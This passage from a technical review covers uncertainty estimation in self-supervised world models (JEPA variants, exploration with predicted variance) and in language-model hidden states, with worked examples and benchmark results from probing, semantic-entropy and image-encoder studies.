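Both encoders could reach zero loss by giving every input the same vector, a failure known as collapse. To discourage it, developers let the loss update only the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights then move a small fraction of the way towards the context encoder's, so the targets change slowly. Other methods add a loss term that decreases as the embeddings spread out.

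Mikulasch and Zenke connect these two approaches in their work on latent distribution matching. They show that blocking the gradient through the target has approximately the same effect as rewarding the entropy of the target embeddings given the context. The approximation holds only if the predictor learns faster than the encoders, and slow copying encourages this.

### What the encoder can drop

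As with hidden pixels, the best prediction under squared error is the mean of the possible targets. Huang gives the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, where the average of the two paths runs into the obstacle.

The lowest possible loss is the variance of the target embedding given the context. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is w·b, where b is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the context contains no information about b. The best prediction is 0 and the loss is w², so a smaller w gives a lower loss. Blocking the gradient stops the loss from shrinking w directly. But if b doesn't help to predict anything, the loss does not train the context encoder to keep it, and weight decay can erode it.

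The loss is also w² if b follows a rule that the predictor has not learned yet. An encoder could therefore drop a learnable feature early in training, and the predictor would then be unable to learn the rule.

Huang tested this filtering on artificial sequences of 20 numbers that mixed a four-dimensional signal with a distractor. With the strongest distractor, a linear probe explained 93% of the variance in the next signal for the JEPA and 58% for a model that predicted the next observation. It explained 50% for a variational autoencoder, which was evaluated on the current signal instead. However, the distractor was partly predictable because it kept 90% of its value from one step to the next. The test shows that the JEPA favoured the signal over a strong distractor, but not that it removes pure noise.

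### Random signals that matter

A car's next turn may be partly random and still matter to a robot. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, prove that latent prediction can retain such signals. The version of their objective that uses a bell curve maximises

−|z − μ(z_C)|² / 2σ² + entropy of z

Here μ is the predictor and σ² is a fixed variance. A one-dimensional example shows why the entropy term helps. The signal has variance 1 and a correlation of ρ between one frame and the next, and the encoder stores it multiplied by w. The average squared error is w²(1 − ρ²), and the entropy is ln w plus a constant. The objective is highest at w² = σ²/(1 − ρ²), where it exceeds the best value for pure noise by ½ ln[1/(1 − ρ²)], or 0.83 for ρ = 0.9. An encoder with few coordinates therefore does better by using them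 for partly random signals than for noise, though it can store noise as well if it has coordinates to spare.

At this optimum, the squared error is σ² whatever the value of ρ, so the error alone doesn't show how random a signal is.

The theorem states that the true signal s can be read from the representation by a linear formula, s = Az + b. In the bell-curve case, it requires that:

- the nuisance in each observation is unrelated to the context once the signal is known;
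- given the context, the signal follows a bell curve whose mean may change but whose covariance is fixed, with some randomness in every direction;
- the contexts are varied enough to shift the signal's mean in every direction;
- training reaches the global optimum, where the model matches the embeddings exactly and they keep everything the context reveals about the signal.

Mikulasch and Zenke consider the last assumption the strongest. The third assumption excludes a signal that the context never helps to predict. A coin that has landed on a table is roughly the kind of signal the theorem is about, because one frame predicts how the coin will look in the next, while static that changes completely in every frame is nuisance.

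In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and 15 nuisance dimensions, the best method of estimating entropy recovered at least 99% of the variance in signals of 5 to 20 dimensions. The share recovered by a common method based on nearby points fell from 83% to 44% as the signal's dimension rose. On pairs of rendered images, most methods recovered most of the linked factors, but some also kept nuisance factors. When only the lighting and background were linked between images, the method that did best in the simulations still encoded 64% of the variance in one coordinate of the object's position.

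These results separate two kinds of aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the signal and nuisance in the observation. The theorem assumes perfect training, so it leaves no epistemic uncertainty to represent.

Mikulasch and Zenke also trained a world model on a simulated hopping robot. Futures sampled from the model had a larger spread than those from the true simulator, which they attribute to nuisance and imperfect learning on top of the real randomness. The predicted spread therefore probably included some epistemic uncertainty that was not labeled as such.

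### VJEPA: predicting a variance

Huang's VJEPA replaces the single prediction with a distribution, usually a Gaussian with a mean and variance for each coordinate. As with a decoder that predicts pixel variances, the best variance includes the model's own error as well as the true spread of outcomes.

Predicting embeddings creates a further problem because the encoder sets their scale. If every embedding shrinks tenfold, the best variance v shrinks a hundredfold and the loss falls by 2.3 per coordinate, even though the embeddings are no more predictable. VJEPA counters this by penalising target distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution. Huang reports that the representation collapses if the penalty is too strong, and that the variances are left uncalibrated if it is too weak. Huang also proves that the best context encoder cannot be constant, but the proof assumes that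 the target encoder already distinguishes some inputs.

The variance can also collapse around isolated training examples. If a context occurs only once, a flexible predictor can set m equal to the target and lower the loss without limit by shrinking v towards zero. The model then gives its smallest variance where it has the least data, although an epistemic estimate should be largest there.

Huang compares sampling from VJEPA to using an ensemble of world models, but with less computation. However, if every model in an ensemble gives left and right equal probability, the models don't disagree at all, while samples from VJEPA still vary. That variation reflects the predicted spread of outcomes, not how other training runs might have turned out.

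### MDN-VJEPA: keeping futures apart

Suppose two equally likely paths pass an obstacle at 0, one at −1 and the other at +1, with a variance of 0.01 around each. A single bell curve with the same overall mean and variance has its highest density, 0.40, at the obstacle. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of bell curves, so that each one can represent a different future. The density of the mixture at the obstacle is practically zero.

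For longer predictions, the model uses one component for the whole sequence. If it drew a component separately at each step, a three-step prediction with two equally likely components would keep the same component throughout only a quarter of the time. Huang reports that the mixture closely recovered known branching outcomes in controlled experiments, and that planning with all the branches led to substantially better decisions than planning with their mean.

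The law of total variance splits the mixture's spread into the average variance within components and the variance between their means. In the robot example, these are 0.01 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed, as in Zhang and Carlone's calculation, because the hidden variable is the choice of future. Huang therefore warns against reading the two parts as aleatoric and epistemic, and notes that estimating uncertainty about the weights would require an ensemble or a Bayesian method. A pedestrian's random choice and a traffic rule that the model has not learned could produce the same two branches.

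MDN-VJEPA sets a minimum variance to keep the loss from falling without limit when a mixture component shrinks around an isolated target. A context with only one training example can still end up with that minimum variance.

### Latent distribution matching

Mikulasch and Zenke's latent distribution matching treats many pretraining methods as attempts to make the distribution of embeddings match an assumed model. For embeddings z and z′ of two related inputs, it maximises

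average of ln P(z, z′) + entropy of (z, z′)

The first term is higher when related embeddings agree as the model P predicts, and the second prevents collapse. Their sum equals the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of embeddings and P, so it is highest when the two distributions match.

Most of their encoders output a single point. In the digit experiment that gave ambiguous digits a wide spread, the encoder instead outputs a probability for each of ten categories. Each training pair is two different images of the same digit, and P assigns a 99% probability to both belonging to the same category. The learned categories matched the true digits with 99% accuracy.

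The agreement term depends on Σ p_k(x) p_k(x′), where p_k is the probability of category k. Splitting a clear 4's probability evenly between two categories halves its agreement with other clear 4s. For a group of lookalike images, half of which are 4s and half 9s, the average agreement is ½ whether the encoder splits each image's probability between the two categories or assigns it all to one. Spreading probability therefore reduces agreement least for images that the encoder cannot tell apart. These images may be ambiguous or may show an unusual handwriting style that more training examples would have made clear.

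The assumed 99% also affects the total spread. The researchers chose that rate, so if the match were perfect, two encodings of the same digit would differ 1% of the time. In preliminary experiments, they found the parameters of P hard to learn when the encoder was probabilistic. Adding a term that rewarded mutual information made almost all the spreads very narrow, so the width depends heavily on the training objective as well as on the images.

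They also built a predictor around a Kalman filter, which tracks a hidden state and a covariance that measures the uncertainty in that state. Trained on recordings of 120 neurons in a rat's brain, the predictor estimated the rat's position with an uncertainty range. The covariance depends on the network's learned noise levels and the observations so far. It omits uncertainty about those noise levels, so the range does not necessarily widen when training data are scarce.

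### Exploration and the noisy television

Exploration is a practical test of an uncertainty estimate, because an agent should seek out what it can learn about. One method rewards the agent for prediction error. This works well in a maze, where the error falls as the agent learns the layout. But if the maze contains a television showing static, the error in predicting the static never falls, and the agent may keep watching it. Huang traces this noisy-television problem to a thought experiment by Burda and colleagues.

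One remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Suppose each frame of static has a feature that is +1 or −1 at random. The best prediction is 0, and its squared error is always 1. If each model estimates the mean from its own 100 observations, the variance between their predictions is about 0.01. Another remedy is to reward learning progress, the recent fall in prediction error, which also approaches zero for static.

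| Situation | Prediction error | Predicted variance | Disagreement | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explored corridor | low | low | low | none |
| New room with a fixed layout | often high | unconstrained | usually high | high while learning |
| Static seen many times | high | high | low | none |

A JEPA could instead avoid the problem by using an encoder that discards the static, so the predictor doesn't have to predict it. However, the objectives that prevent collapse can encourage the encoder to store noise in spare coordinates.

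### EpicWorldModel

Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, use predicted variance to guide exploration when part of the scene is hidden. Their predictor turns random noise vectors into samples of possible future embeddings. For each candidate plan, they draw ten samples and calculate the variance in each coordinate. The planner then minimises

distance from the predicted embeddings to the goal − β × average variance

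A positive β favours plans with uncertain results. In a large maze that the agent saw through a limited field of view, two versions of the new method reached the goal in 84% and 86% of trials. LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts a single future, reached it in 64.5%, and in 74% with 20 times as many candidate plans. In a harder maze with a four-legged robot, the new method did about as well as the older ones.

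The clearest test of the variance bonus is a simulated kitchen task from Feng and colleagues, in which a robot had to reach a goal that was sometimes outside its view or behind furniture. Over 60 trials, LeWorldModel succeeded in 45%, the new predictor without the bonus in 71.7%, and the same predictor with the bonus in 80%. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting several futures rather than from the bonus.

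| Share of goal visible | LeWorldModel | New predictor, no bonus | New predictor, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.95 or more | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus appears to help when the goal is mostly hidden, but that result rests on six trials.

The variance can be useful here even though it measures the spread of outcomes. Suppose a set of kitchens look alike from the robot's starting point, but the fridge is on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest. The best prediction from that view gives each side an equal chance. Given only that view, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and training on more such kitchens would not remove it. But the fridge in any one kitchen stays in place, so the robot can find out which side it is on by turning around.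 Under the broader definition that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prefer, the uncertainty is epistemic because the robot can remove it this way.

A television showing static could have the same predicted variance, and watching it would not reduce uncertainty about the next frame. Feng and colleagues call the variation among samples "disagreement" and relate it to expected information gain. In their calculation, though, the information gained is about the random noise vector fed to the predictor, not the kitchen. Their tasks don't appear to include a source of pure randomness, so the results don't show whether the planner would get stuck watching one.

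Comparing two looks within each sampled future could distinguish uncertainty about a fridge's position from static. If a feature is +1 when the fridge is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, its values at the two looks always match, so their covariance across samples is 1. For static, the covariance is 0. EpicWorldModel already samples several future embeddings together, so its samples may contain this information, but the bonus uses only their variance.

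Even this covariance would not reveal a lack of training data. If the fridge was on the right in every training kitchen, the predictor could place it there with almost no variance, and several models trained on the same kitchens could all predict the same position.

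## Next-token prediction and what language models' hidden states record

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy on the token that came next, so the probabilities for any single token combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. But documents often repeat a fact, and a model can predict the later mentions better if it treats facts differently from free choices of wording. Several research groups have looked for signs of this difference in models' hidden states, the vectors of activations inside each layer.

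### Two blanks with equal entropy

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

Suppose a model has not learned where Vänern is. For the first sentence, it gives Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark a probability of 25% each, and for the second, it gives "a", "the", "located" and "Sweden's" 25% each. Suppose also that every document completes the first sentence with "Sweden", while writers use the four continuations of the second equally often.

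| | "Vänern is the largest lake in" | "Vänern is" |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected loss | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Irreducible part | 0 | 2 bits |
| Reducible part | 2 bits | 0 |
| Lowest expected loss on a second mention, given the first | 0 | 2 bits |

The first two rows are the same for both sentences, so neither the model's entropy nor its loss shows which uncertainty it could have avoided. Good calibration does not show this either. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated.

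### What a second mention reveals

The last row of the table is where the sentences differ, and ordinary training does reward a model for getting that row right. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For two mentions y₁ and y₂ of the same thing, this sum is

−ln q(y₁) − ln q(y₂ | y₁) = −ln q(y₁, y₂)

Next-token prediction therefore also trains the model on the joint distribution of all the text in a document. Johnson and colleagues had to collect pairs of answers, but text sometimes contains them already. After reading that Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden, a model should put nearly all its probability on "Sweden" the next time. Reading one sentence that begins "Vänern is a" should hardly change its prediction of the word that follows the next "Vänern is". Under their formula for pairs, the epistemic variance is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.19 for each country and 0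 for each of the open continuations.

However, repetition within a document is ambiguous evidence. If a new novel contains the words "The detective's name was", no amount of training could teach a model which name the author chose. But the name stays the same for the rest of the book, so a good model copies it. Copying shows only that the model treats the name as fixed within that document. Agreement across separate documents is better evidence of a fact that the model could have learned with more training.

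A similar argument applies to hidden causes of text that vary from one document to another. Suppose each document records the tosses of one coin, and every bias is equally common. After h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), by Bayes' rule. This is ½ before the first toss and ½ again after 50 heads in 100 tosses, but one more head raises it to 0.67 from the first state and only to 0.505 from the second. The two contexts require the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it, so a model with the lowest possible loss has to distinguish them somewhere. The information it needs is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden cause, here the coin's bias. Uncertainty about the bias is aleatoric for a model that sees only the tosses so far, because further training would not reduce it, although seeing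 more tosses would.

The loss doesn't determine where in the network this information has to be. A recurrent network passes a single vector from each token to the next, so that vector must contain the belief state. A transformer, the usual design for language models, has access to all the earlier tokens, so it could wait until the second mention of Vänern to compute whether the first settles the answer. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that factual tokens may depend more on information from earlier in the text, which would be a reason for the model to compute the difference at the first mention too. At every blank, the model's prediction must account for any earlier answer that applies, and whether one applies depends on the type of blank.

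Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a transformer can learn this. They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. The first bit of each question marked it as either fixed, with one random answer that was reused as in world B, or random, with an answer redrawn at random every time as in world A. The training texts sometimes repeated a question so that the model could copy the earlier answer.

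After training, the researchers picked a question of each type for which the model gave both answers roughly equal probability. They then prefixed each question with a copy of itself and an answer. The model moved its prediction towards the supplied answer for the fixed type, even if that answer was wrong, but kept its prediction the same for the random type. Bayes' rule requires both responses of a model that has not memorised the answer and has only read true ones. Unlike ordinary text, each question began with a bit that marked its type, which made the task easier.

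### Using a larger model as the reference

Nobody knows the true next-token probabilities for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger language model's predictions as a substitute. They called a small model's uncertainty about a token epistemic when a much larger model was almost certain, and "aleatoric-like" when the larger model was also uncertain. They then trained probes to predict this label from the small model's hidden states alone.

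A small model's entropy is strongly correlated with a large model's, so a probe could do well just by measuring total uncertainty. To prevent this, the researchers used only tokens for which the small model's entropy was within a narrow band, usually 2 to 3 bits. The large model's entropy had to be either below 0.2 bits or within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They also balanced the two classes for each preceding token, because some tokens, such as a full stop, usually come before an uncertain prediction. For the LLaMA models, the text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, which made memorisation unlikely.

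The table compares AUROCs for linear probes trained only on Wikipedia with the best threshold on the small model's entropy. The model names include the number of parameters in billions (B).

| Small and large model | Test text | Linear probe | Entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.59 |
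| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Computer code | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Computer code | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Total uncertainty was nearly constant within the band, so the probes must have used information about the kind of uncertainty. For LLaMA 7B, they worked best on a middle layer. On the parliamentary text, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on the middle layer and 0.65 on the final layer. This suggests that some of the information fades as the network computes its output probabilities.

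It is less clear what the probes detected. A probe could learn that dates and surnames usually have one right answer and, since the total uncertainty is fixed, classify the uncertainty about them as probably epistemic. That would be useful, but it would depend on the type of text and not on any record of what the model has learned. In Pythia, a probe of the first layer already did fairly well, and Ahdritz and colleagues treat that result as a rough ceiling on what shallow cues can achieve. They also probed the final layer of an early version of Pythia, from training step 9,000 of 143,000. This probe did at least as well on Wikipedia as one trained on the finished model (0.91 against 0.86), but much worse on code (0.57 against 0.75). The part of the signal that carries over to other kinds of text may therefore develop later in training.

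The labels are imperfect too. The "aleatoric-like" class includes tokens where both models lacked knowledge, and tokens where both kinds of uncertainty were present. A larger model may also be certain about a passage only because it has memorised it. The researchers tried to avoid these problems by writing prompts from a database of facts. Some asked who wrote a particular book, which has one answer, and others asked for a book by an author with at least five. But they could not produce a varied enough set, and the models did not respond to the prompts as expected.

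Leaving out borderline tokens also made the task easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues put them back and divided the classes at 1 bit, the linear probe's accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from 85% to about 75%, and it was close to chance near the boundary. They then trained probes to predict the larger model's entropy as a number, without balancing the classes. The linear probe had a mean squared error of 0.37, hardly better than the 0.39 from using the small model's entropy as the prediction. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 0.29, but it found only 14% of the tokens for which the larger model's entropy was below 1 bit, and 70% of the tokens it flagged were below 1 bit.

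### The repeated-prompt test

Ahdritz and colleagues used the copying behaviour in the bit task to design a test that needs no trained probe. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens after a prompt, they built a text consisting of the prompt, the token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the prompt again. They measured the entropy of the model's next prediction after each text and kept the lowest value. A low value means that the model copied at least one of the suggested tokens, which they took as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The test resembles Johnson and colleagues' pair prediction but requires no training on pairs.

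For LLaMA 7B, with labels from the 30B model, the test had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the model's original entropy. With labels from the 65B model, the test's AUROC was 0.68. When LLaMA 30B was the small model, the test scored 0.61 and the original entropy 0.55. The test therefore detects something that the original probabilities do not show, but much less reliably than the trained probes.

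Some of its apparent mistakes may come from the labels. In one failure, the missing token was part of a person's dates of birth and death. The 30B model was uncertain, so the token was labeled aleatoric, but the date is a fact and copying it would be sensible.

The test failed on Pythia. With labels from Pythia 12B, the AUROC on Wikipedia was 0.53 or 0.54 for three smaller versions, no better than their original entropy achieved. These models tended to repeat whatever the context contained, regardless of the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues did not find a definite cause, but they suspect the markers between documents. LLaMA's vocabulary has separate markers for the beginning and end of a document, while Pythia's training data had only end markers. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, the AUROC was 0.68 with the beginning marker, 0.62 with only the end marker and 0.56 with no marker.

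Within one document, a model should copy both facts and arbitrary choices that stay fixed, such as the detective's name. Copying only the facts becomes reasonable when a new document starts, which may be why the marker matters. Even then, an exact repeat of a long passage often comes from a duplicated web page, in which case the model should predict every word of the copy. Pythia's behaviour would then be a reasonable response to repeated text and would not be evidence about its uncertainty.

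### The 2026 retest

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly studied how disagreement between separately trained models changes with size, but they also retested linear probes on four families of public language models. Their probe had to predict the amount of reducible loss in each context, which they estimated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of a stronger reference model and the smaller model, averaged over two or three models of the same size. They followed Ahdritz and colleagues' training procedure and used validation data to choose between the middle and final layers.

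They report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the target's variance. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. The table shows the largest model tested in each family.

| Model family | Largest size | Linear probe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.100 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 598 million | −0.083 | 0.127 |
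| Qwen | 14 billion | −1.349 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | −1.591 | 0.116 |

The model's own entropy did better than the probe in every family, but it explained little. Disagreement between models did better than both, with values from 0.27 to 0.54.

These results do not necessarily contradict an AUROC of 0.94, because the two experiments measured different things. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, while R² also penalises predictions on the wrong scale. If the true values are 0 and 1 and a probe predicts 1 and 2, it ranks them perfectly but has an R² of −3.

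The targets also differ, because Ahdritz and colleagues' label depends on how certain the larger model is, not on which tokens it prefers. Suppose the small model gives four words probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the larger model gives them 10%, 70%, 10% and 10%. Both predictions have an entropy of 1.36 bits, so the token would count as aleatoric-like if the small model's entropy were within the chosen band. But the divergence between the predictions is 1.68 bits, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues would count as a large reducible loss.

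The choice of examples and the amount of training data probably also matter. The 0.94 comes from a balanced set of clear cases within a narrow band of entropy, while the retest sampled positions throughout ordinary web text. Ahdritz and colleagues drew their training examples from a collection of about 18.5 million tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted each probe on 1,152 contexts, fewer than the several thousand weights in a linear probe for a model with 14 billion parameters. They note that their comparison holds only for this amount of data and fitting procedure. With so few examples, a bad result for the largest models could come from poor fitting, so it is weak evidence that the information is missing.

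Both findings can therefore be true. A linear probe can distinguish many clear cases of missing knowledge from cases in which a larger model is also uncertain. Nobody has shown that it can estimate the amount of epistemic uncertainty in an arbitrary context, and the weak result of Ahdritz and colleagues' linear regression suggested that this would be hard. To find out how much of the difference comes from the measure of success, researchers would need to fit probes to both targets on the same large sample and report both the ranking and the error.

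### Probes that predict correctness

Most uncertainty probes for language models have the more practical aim of predicting whether an answer is correct. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using multiple-choice questions so that varied wording would not affect the result. The probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for a linear probe on the hidden states at the answer. Almost all the improvement was in one model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 0.65 to 0.83. The researchers' own method models how each layer changes the one before it, with separate Bayesian regressions for right and wrong answers. It improved on the linear probe's AUROC by less than 0.001.

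A correctness probe estimates total uncertainty about the answer. If every question has one right answer, the aleatoric part is close to zero, so nearly all of the total is epistemic. A good result then doesn't show that the hidden states separate the two kinds, because the choice of questions has already separated them.

Semantic entropy is a common alternative for open-ended questions. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. Grouping removes the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from the choice of words, but the entropy still combines uncertainty over which of several valid answers to give with the model's ignorance. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) recount in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* that these probes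 gave a useful signal even before the model began its answer. Because the probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, their predictions also combine the two kinds of uncertainty. On a set of trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues' probe of correctness had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, measure how much hidden states vary between sampled answers. They take one middle-layer vector from each of ten answers and make these the columns of a matrix. They rescale the matrix's singular values to sum to 1, compute their entropy H, and use exp(H) as the score. The score is 1 if all ten vectors are identical and 2 if five point in one direction and five of the same length point in a perpendicular direction, so it is roughly the number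 of different meanings among the answers. Averaged over four sets of questions, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.75 and 0.78 for each of three models, within 0.006 of semantic entropy's.

This score also measures total uncertainty. A well-informed model asked to name a Scandinavian country might answer Sweden, Norway and Denmark about equally often, and the score could be close to 3. The benchmark may hide this problem, because Wang and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if its wording overlaps too little with the reference answer. A valid alternative that is not in the reference would therefore count as an error.

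### Questions with several valid answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty quantification for language models fails under ambiguity. A calculation shows one way this can happen. Each question below has either one correct answer, A, or two valid answers, A and B, that well-informed people give equally often.

| Valid answers | Model's probabilities for A and B | Entropy | Reducible loss |
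|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A only | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |
| A and B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |
| A and B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.74 bits |

In the first two rows, entropy is higher when the reducible loss is higher, so entropy looks like a good epistemic score. In the last two rows the order reverses, and the model that has almost missed the second answer appears more certain than the model that has learned the true distribution. A benchmark in which every question has one answer would include only rows like the first two.

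Semantic entropy would give the same figures, because A and B have different meanings. A probe that predicts whether a sampled answer is valid would score both of the last two rows highly, so it would not detect that one model has nearly missed a valid answer. To detect this, researchers need to compare the model with the full distribution of valid answers.

There is some evidence that hidden states respond differently to ambiguity and to missing knowledge. Hager and colleagues wanted to train correctness probes for models that already answer almost all the available training questions correctly, so they deliberately made the models worse, either by switching off random units in the attention layers or by training the models to unlearn easy science questions. They trained linear probes on the damaged models' hidden states, then applied the probes to the original models on harder questions.

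Switching off units improved the probes' Brier score, the mean squared error of their probabilities, in 11 of 12 comparisons, and unlearning improved it in 10. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of very hard science questions, switching off units lowered the Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227 for a probe applied after the answer. The gain came mostly from calibration, meaning more realistic probabilities. The probes did not get better at ranking answers, and in the Llama case the AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.685 to 0.624.

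Hager and colleagues also report that training a probe on ambiguous or unanswerable questions to recognise aleatoric uncertainty did not help it recognise epistemic uncertainty. If hidden states contained only one general signal of uncertainty, this training should have helped. But unanswerable questions may have distinctive wording, and a probe that had learned to detect the wording would also fail to recognise epistemic uncertainty.

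Unlearning could be half of a proper separation test, because it changes what the model has learned but not the question. For the other half, researchers would have to make a familiar question ambiguous, for example by removing a detail that settles its meaning, and check that the output of a probe for missing knowledge does not change.

### Uncertainty along reasoning traces

Many recent models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, computed three scores at every token of such traces. Two of them, which they call aleatoric, are the entropy of the next-token probabilities and p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. The third, which they call epistemic, is the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the model's weights.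 They also computed each score for the model's final answer.

They summarised each score by its average level early, midway and late in the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the final answer was right. On school mathematics problems, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.80. Uncertainty was usually higher in traces that led to wrong answers, and it fell less steeply.

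The first two scores measure total uncertainty because they use only a single model's next-token probabilities. Each problem has one expected answer, but the model can word every step in many ways, so both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty contribute to the scores.

The third score has a better claim to be epistemic, because it estimates how much p would vary if the weights did. If the weights vary slightly, by the same amount in every direction, the variance of p is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. For a choice between two tokens, p depends on the difference u between their scores, and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of u. The epistemic score is therefore

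[p(1 − p)]² × |gradient of u|²

The first factor is the square of one of the aleatoric scores. With the gradient of u fixed, moving p from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the epistemic score about 640 times smaller, whether or not the confidence is justified. The two scores can therefore vary independently only if the second factor compensates.

On final answers, the epistemic score was lower for wrong answers than for right ones, while the other scores were mostly higher. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the wrong answers were more similar to the models' training data. The difference between the scores suggests that the gradient adds information to the probabilities. But a small gradient shows that an answer is insensitive to changes in the weights, which could have causes other than similarity to the training data. The training data affect this score only through the finished weights, whereas BayesVLM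 uses a sample of training data to estimate which directions in the weights the data left uncertain.

One of their examples shows how ambiguity can look like an error. Qwen 3 was asked how much more likely one outcome of rolling a die was than another. It correctly computed probabilities of 50% and 25%, then considered both their difference and their ratio. It answered with the ratio, 200%, but the expected answer was the difference, 25%. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding level where it committed to the ratio. The researchers mark this as the first error in the trace, but more arithmetic training would not have shown the model which meaning the question's author intended.

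## Uncertainty scores and feature density in pretrained image encoders

Unlike a language model, which outputs probabilities, a pretrained image encoder usually outputs only a vector, so its users need another source of uncertainty estimates. Some researchers train a small extra network to compute an uncertainty score from the vector. Others measure how far the vector lies from the vectors of familiar images. They usually present the trained scores as aleatoric and the distances as epistemic, but the evidence for each label is incomplete.

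### Checking a score against nearest neighbours

Nobody knows the correct vector for an image, so it is hard to check a score that claims to say how uncertain the vector is. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, test whether the score predicts which vectors are misplaced. Their Uncertainty-aware Representation Learning benchmark pretrains an encoder and its score on ImageNet-1k, then applies both to photographs of birds, cars and products for sale online, whose classes did not appear in pretraining. The test has four steps:

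1. Compute a vector and an uncertainty score for every new image.
2. Find the image whose vector is most similar.
3. Count the vector as correct if both images have the same class label.
4. Compute the chance that an incorrect vector has a higher score than a correct one.

The result is an AUROC, which they call the R-AUROC. Suppose two misplaced images have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correctly placed ones have 0.5 and 0.1. The misplaced image has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the R-AUROC is 0.75. Adding 5 to every score would not change the R-AUROC, so a method can't raise it just by giving all the images in an unfamiliar dataset a high score.

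Kirchhof and colleagues compared eleven methods on a ResNet and a vision transformer. On the ResNet, the contrastive loss MCInfoNCE did best, with an average R-AUROC of 0.569. On the transformer, loss prediction did best (0.568). In this method, a small network learns to predict the classifier's loss on each image. MCInfoNCE came last on the transformer, which Kirchhof attributes to the gradients for the vectors being orders of magnitude stronger during training than those for the uncertainties. Ensembles and the entropy of the ImageNet class probabilities transferred poorly.

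The best scores were not far above chance. A network trained on the new classes reached 0.68, and ordinary training on two to five labelled images per class matched the best pretrained scores. Performance on ImageNet did not predict which methods would transfer (the rank correlation was 0.09). The uncertainty scores of models with a higher R-AUROC also correlated better with disagreement among human annotators about the images, but the best rank correlations were only about 0.1.

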